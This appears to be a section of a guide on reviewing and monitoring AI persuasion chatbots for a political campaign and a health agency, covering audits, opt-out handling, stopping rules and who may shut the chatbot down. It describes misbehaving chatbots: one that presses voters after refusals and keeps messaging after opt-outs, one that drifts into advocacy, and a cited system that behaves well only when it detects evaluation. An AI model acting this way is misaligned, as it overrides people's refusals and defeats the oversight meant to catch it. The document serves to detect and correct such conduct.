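| Does it protect vulnerable voters? | Test conversations as a lonely widower and a first-time voter | Not at first | Stop campaigning when someone confides a loss, and link to the election office for voting rules |
| Do people accept it afterwards? | Opt-outs and a follow-up survey | Mostly | Enforce informal opt-outs, and repeat the notice about data |

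The original plan fails at the first question because OpenAI bans campaign chatbots. The vendor switches to an open-weight model, which it can download and run itself, after checking that the licence permits campaigning. It can no longer rely on any earlier tests, because the new model may invent different facts and respond differently to refusals.

The chatbot would clearly be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The high-risk requirements won't apply by June 2027, and may never apply if the vendor doesn't substantially modify the chatbot. The reviewer still asks for a written risk assessment and a named person in charge, because voters need the same protection before December 2027 as after it.

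In the first audit, 12 of the 475 replies contain errors, nine of them about Novak's opponent. The vendor then gives the model a list of sourced statements about the opponent's record and has it decline other questions about her. A new sample of 475 replies contains one error, so the chatbot passes.

To compare the chatbot with a leaflet, the campaign sends half of its 8,000 contacts a text from the chatbot and the other half an ordinary text linking to a digital leaflet. About 1,200 people in each group answer a survey. Support for Novak is 72% in the chatbot group and 71% in the leaflet group, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, the campaign would need about 8,200 respondents in each group, more than its whole contact list.

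The vendor's promise of 1,500 extra votes now looks absurd, since nearly one in five people on a list of mostly supporters would have to switch to Novak. But the missing benefit doesn't count against deployment as it did for the health agency, because the agency justified persuasion by the illness it would prevent, while a campaign may openly try to win votes even if its efforts prove ineffective.

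Of the 4,000 people who got the chatbot's text, 136 (3.4%) opted out, compared with 80 of the 4,000 (2.0%) who got the leaflet. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so people probably found the chatbot more irritating. That isn't a good reason to ban it, because opting out should have stopped the messages. A very low opt-out rate could even be a bad sign if voters can't work out how to opt out.

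However, 12 of the 136 wrote things like "leave me alone" and still got another message. The reviewer suspends the chatbot until the vendor fixes this. The model can help recognise an informal opt-out, but ordinary software should then block further messages to that number, because a model might not follow an instruction to stop.

The campaign should send its follow-up survey after the first few hundred conversations, while it can still act on the answers. Of 300 people who reply after seeing the chatbot's instructions, 45 object to how it treated them. Thirty of them hadn't realised the campaign kept their answers, although this was stated in the opening text and most people in the recall survey knew whose chatbot it was. The campaign therefore repeats the notice whenever someone begins to share personal information. A transcript audit would have missed this problem because the chatbot had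 made the required disclosure every time.

### Common failures and how they show in the logs

A chatbot can get worse after it passes review if the supplier updates the model or a designer edits the instructions. The European Commission also describes an AI system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it and behaves well only then. Sponsors therefore need to keep checking real conversations as well as test ones.

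| Failure | How it shows in the logs | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing after a refusal | New arguments after a clear "no", or any message after an opt-out | Stop messages to that person at once; pause the chatbot if it happens twice in a week |
| Invented facts | Claims that match no approved source | Pause after three wrong replies in a weekly sample of 100, or one dangerous error |
| Drift from informing to advocating | More unrequested recommendations and fewer mentions of risks in answers to the same questions | Return to the last approved version |
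| Worse results in one group | More errors, complaints or abandoned conversations in one language or district | Pause the chatbot for that group and offer help of equal quality |

Searching for "no" and "stop" misses many refusals. A father might write, "We've talked about it and we're happy as we are." A second model can look for such replies, but people should check a sample of the conversations it didn't flag as well as those it did. If the HPV chatbot asks a parent whether she wants to hear why the agency disagrees, then argues before she answers, the reviewer should count that as pressing.

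The rule for invented facts detects a serious decline quickly and causes few false alarms. If the error rate rose to 5%, a weekly sample of 100 replies would have about an 88% chance of containing at least three errors. If the rate were one in 500, that would happen only about one week in 900. A single dangerous error, such as a wrong polling date, is enough to pause the chatbot, because the harm from that error doesn't depend on the average error rate.

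Drift is harder to notice because each reply may be acceptable by itself. The agency can detect it by asking the chatbot the same 200 factual questions every week. Suppose 6% of the answers included an unrequested recommendation to vaccinate in the first month, and 22% do after a model update. The chatbot has gone back to persuading parents, even though nobody changed its instructions.

An average can hide very poor results in a small group. If 5% of replies are in Arabic and one in ten of those is wrong, the overall error rate is still below 1% if 0.4% of the other replies are wrong. The agency should therefore report errors separately for each language. This doesn't require recording parents' ethnicity or income, and the agency can use invented users to test for other differences.

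This monitoring requires logs, which contain children's medical details and people's political opinions. Keeping the logs forever would put people's privacy at risk, but deleting them immediately would make most of these failures impossible to detect. A reasonable compromise is to delete conversations after 30 days, except for a small audit sample without names or phone numbers. The software must also keep the phone numbers of people who opted out, since otherwise it might text them again.

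### Who can stop the chatbot, and when

Each sponsor should name someone who can switch the chatbot off without asking permission and whose job doesn't depend on bookings or votes. An outside auditor makes sense for Novak's campaign, because almost everyone in it wants her to win.

Restarting a paused chatbot should be harder than pausing it. The sponsor first has to find and fix the cause, then pass an audit on new conversations, since a designer can easily make a chatbot answer the old test questions correctly without fixing the problem. The sponsor should withdraw a chatbot that fails two audits in a row after a pause. The agency should also close its chatbot if parents who used it come to trust the agency less than parents who got the leaflet do.

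A campaign has less time to correct mistakes. From the day before the election, Novak's chatbot should stop arguing and only direct people to the election office, because a false claim that evening could reach voters too late for anyone to correct it. Once the polls close, the campaign should shut the chatbot down and delete the conversations.
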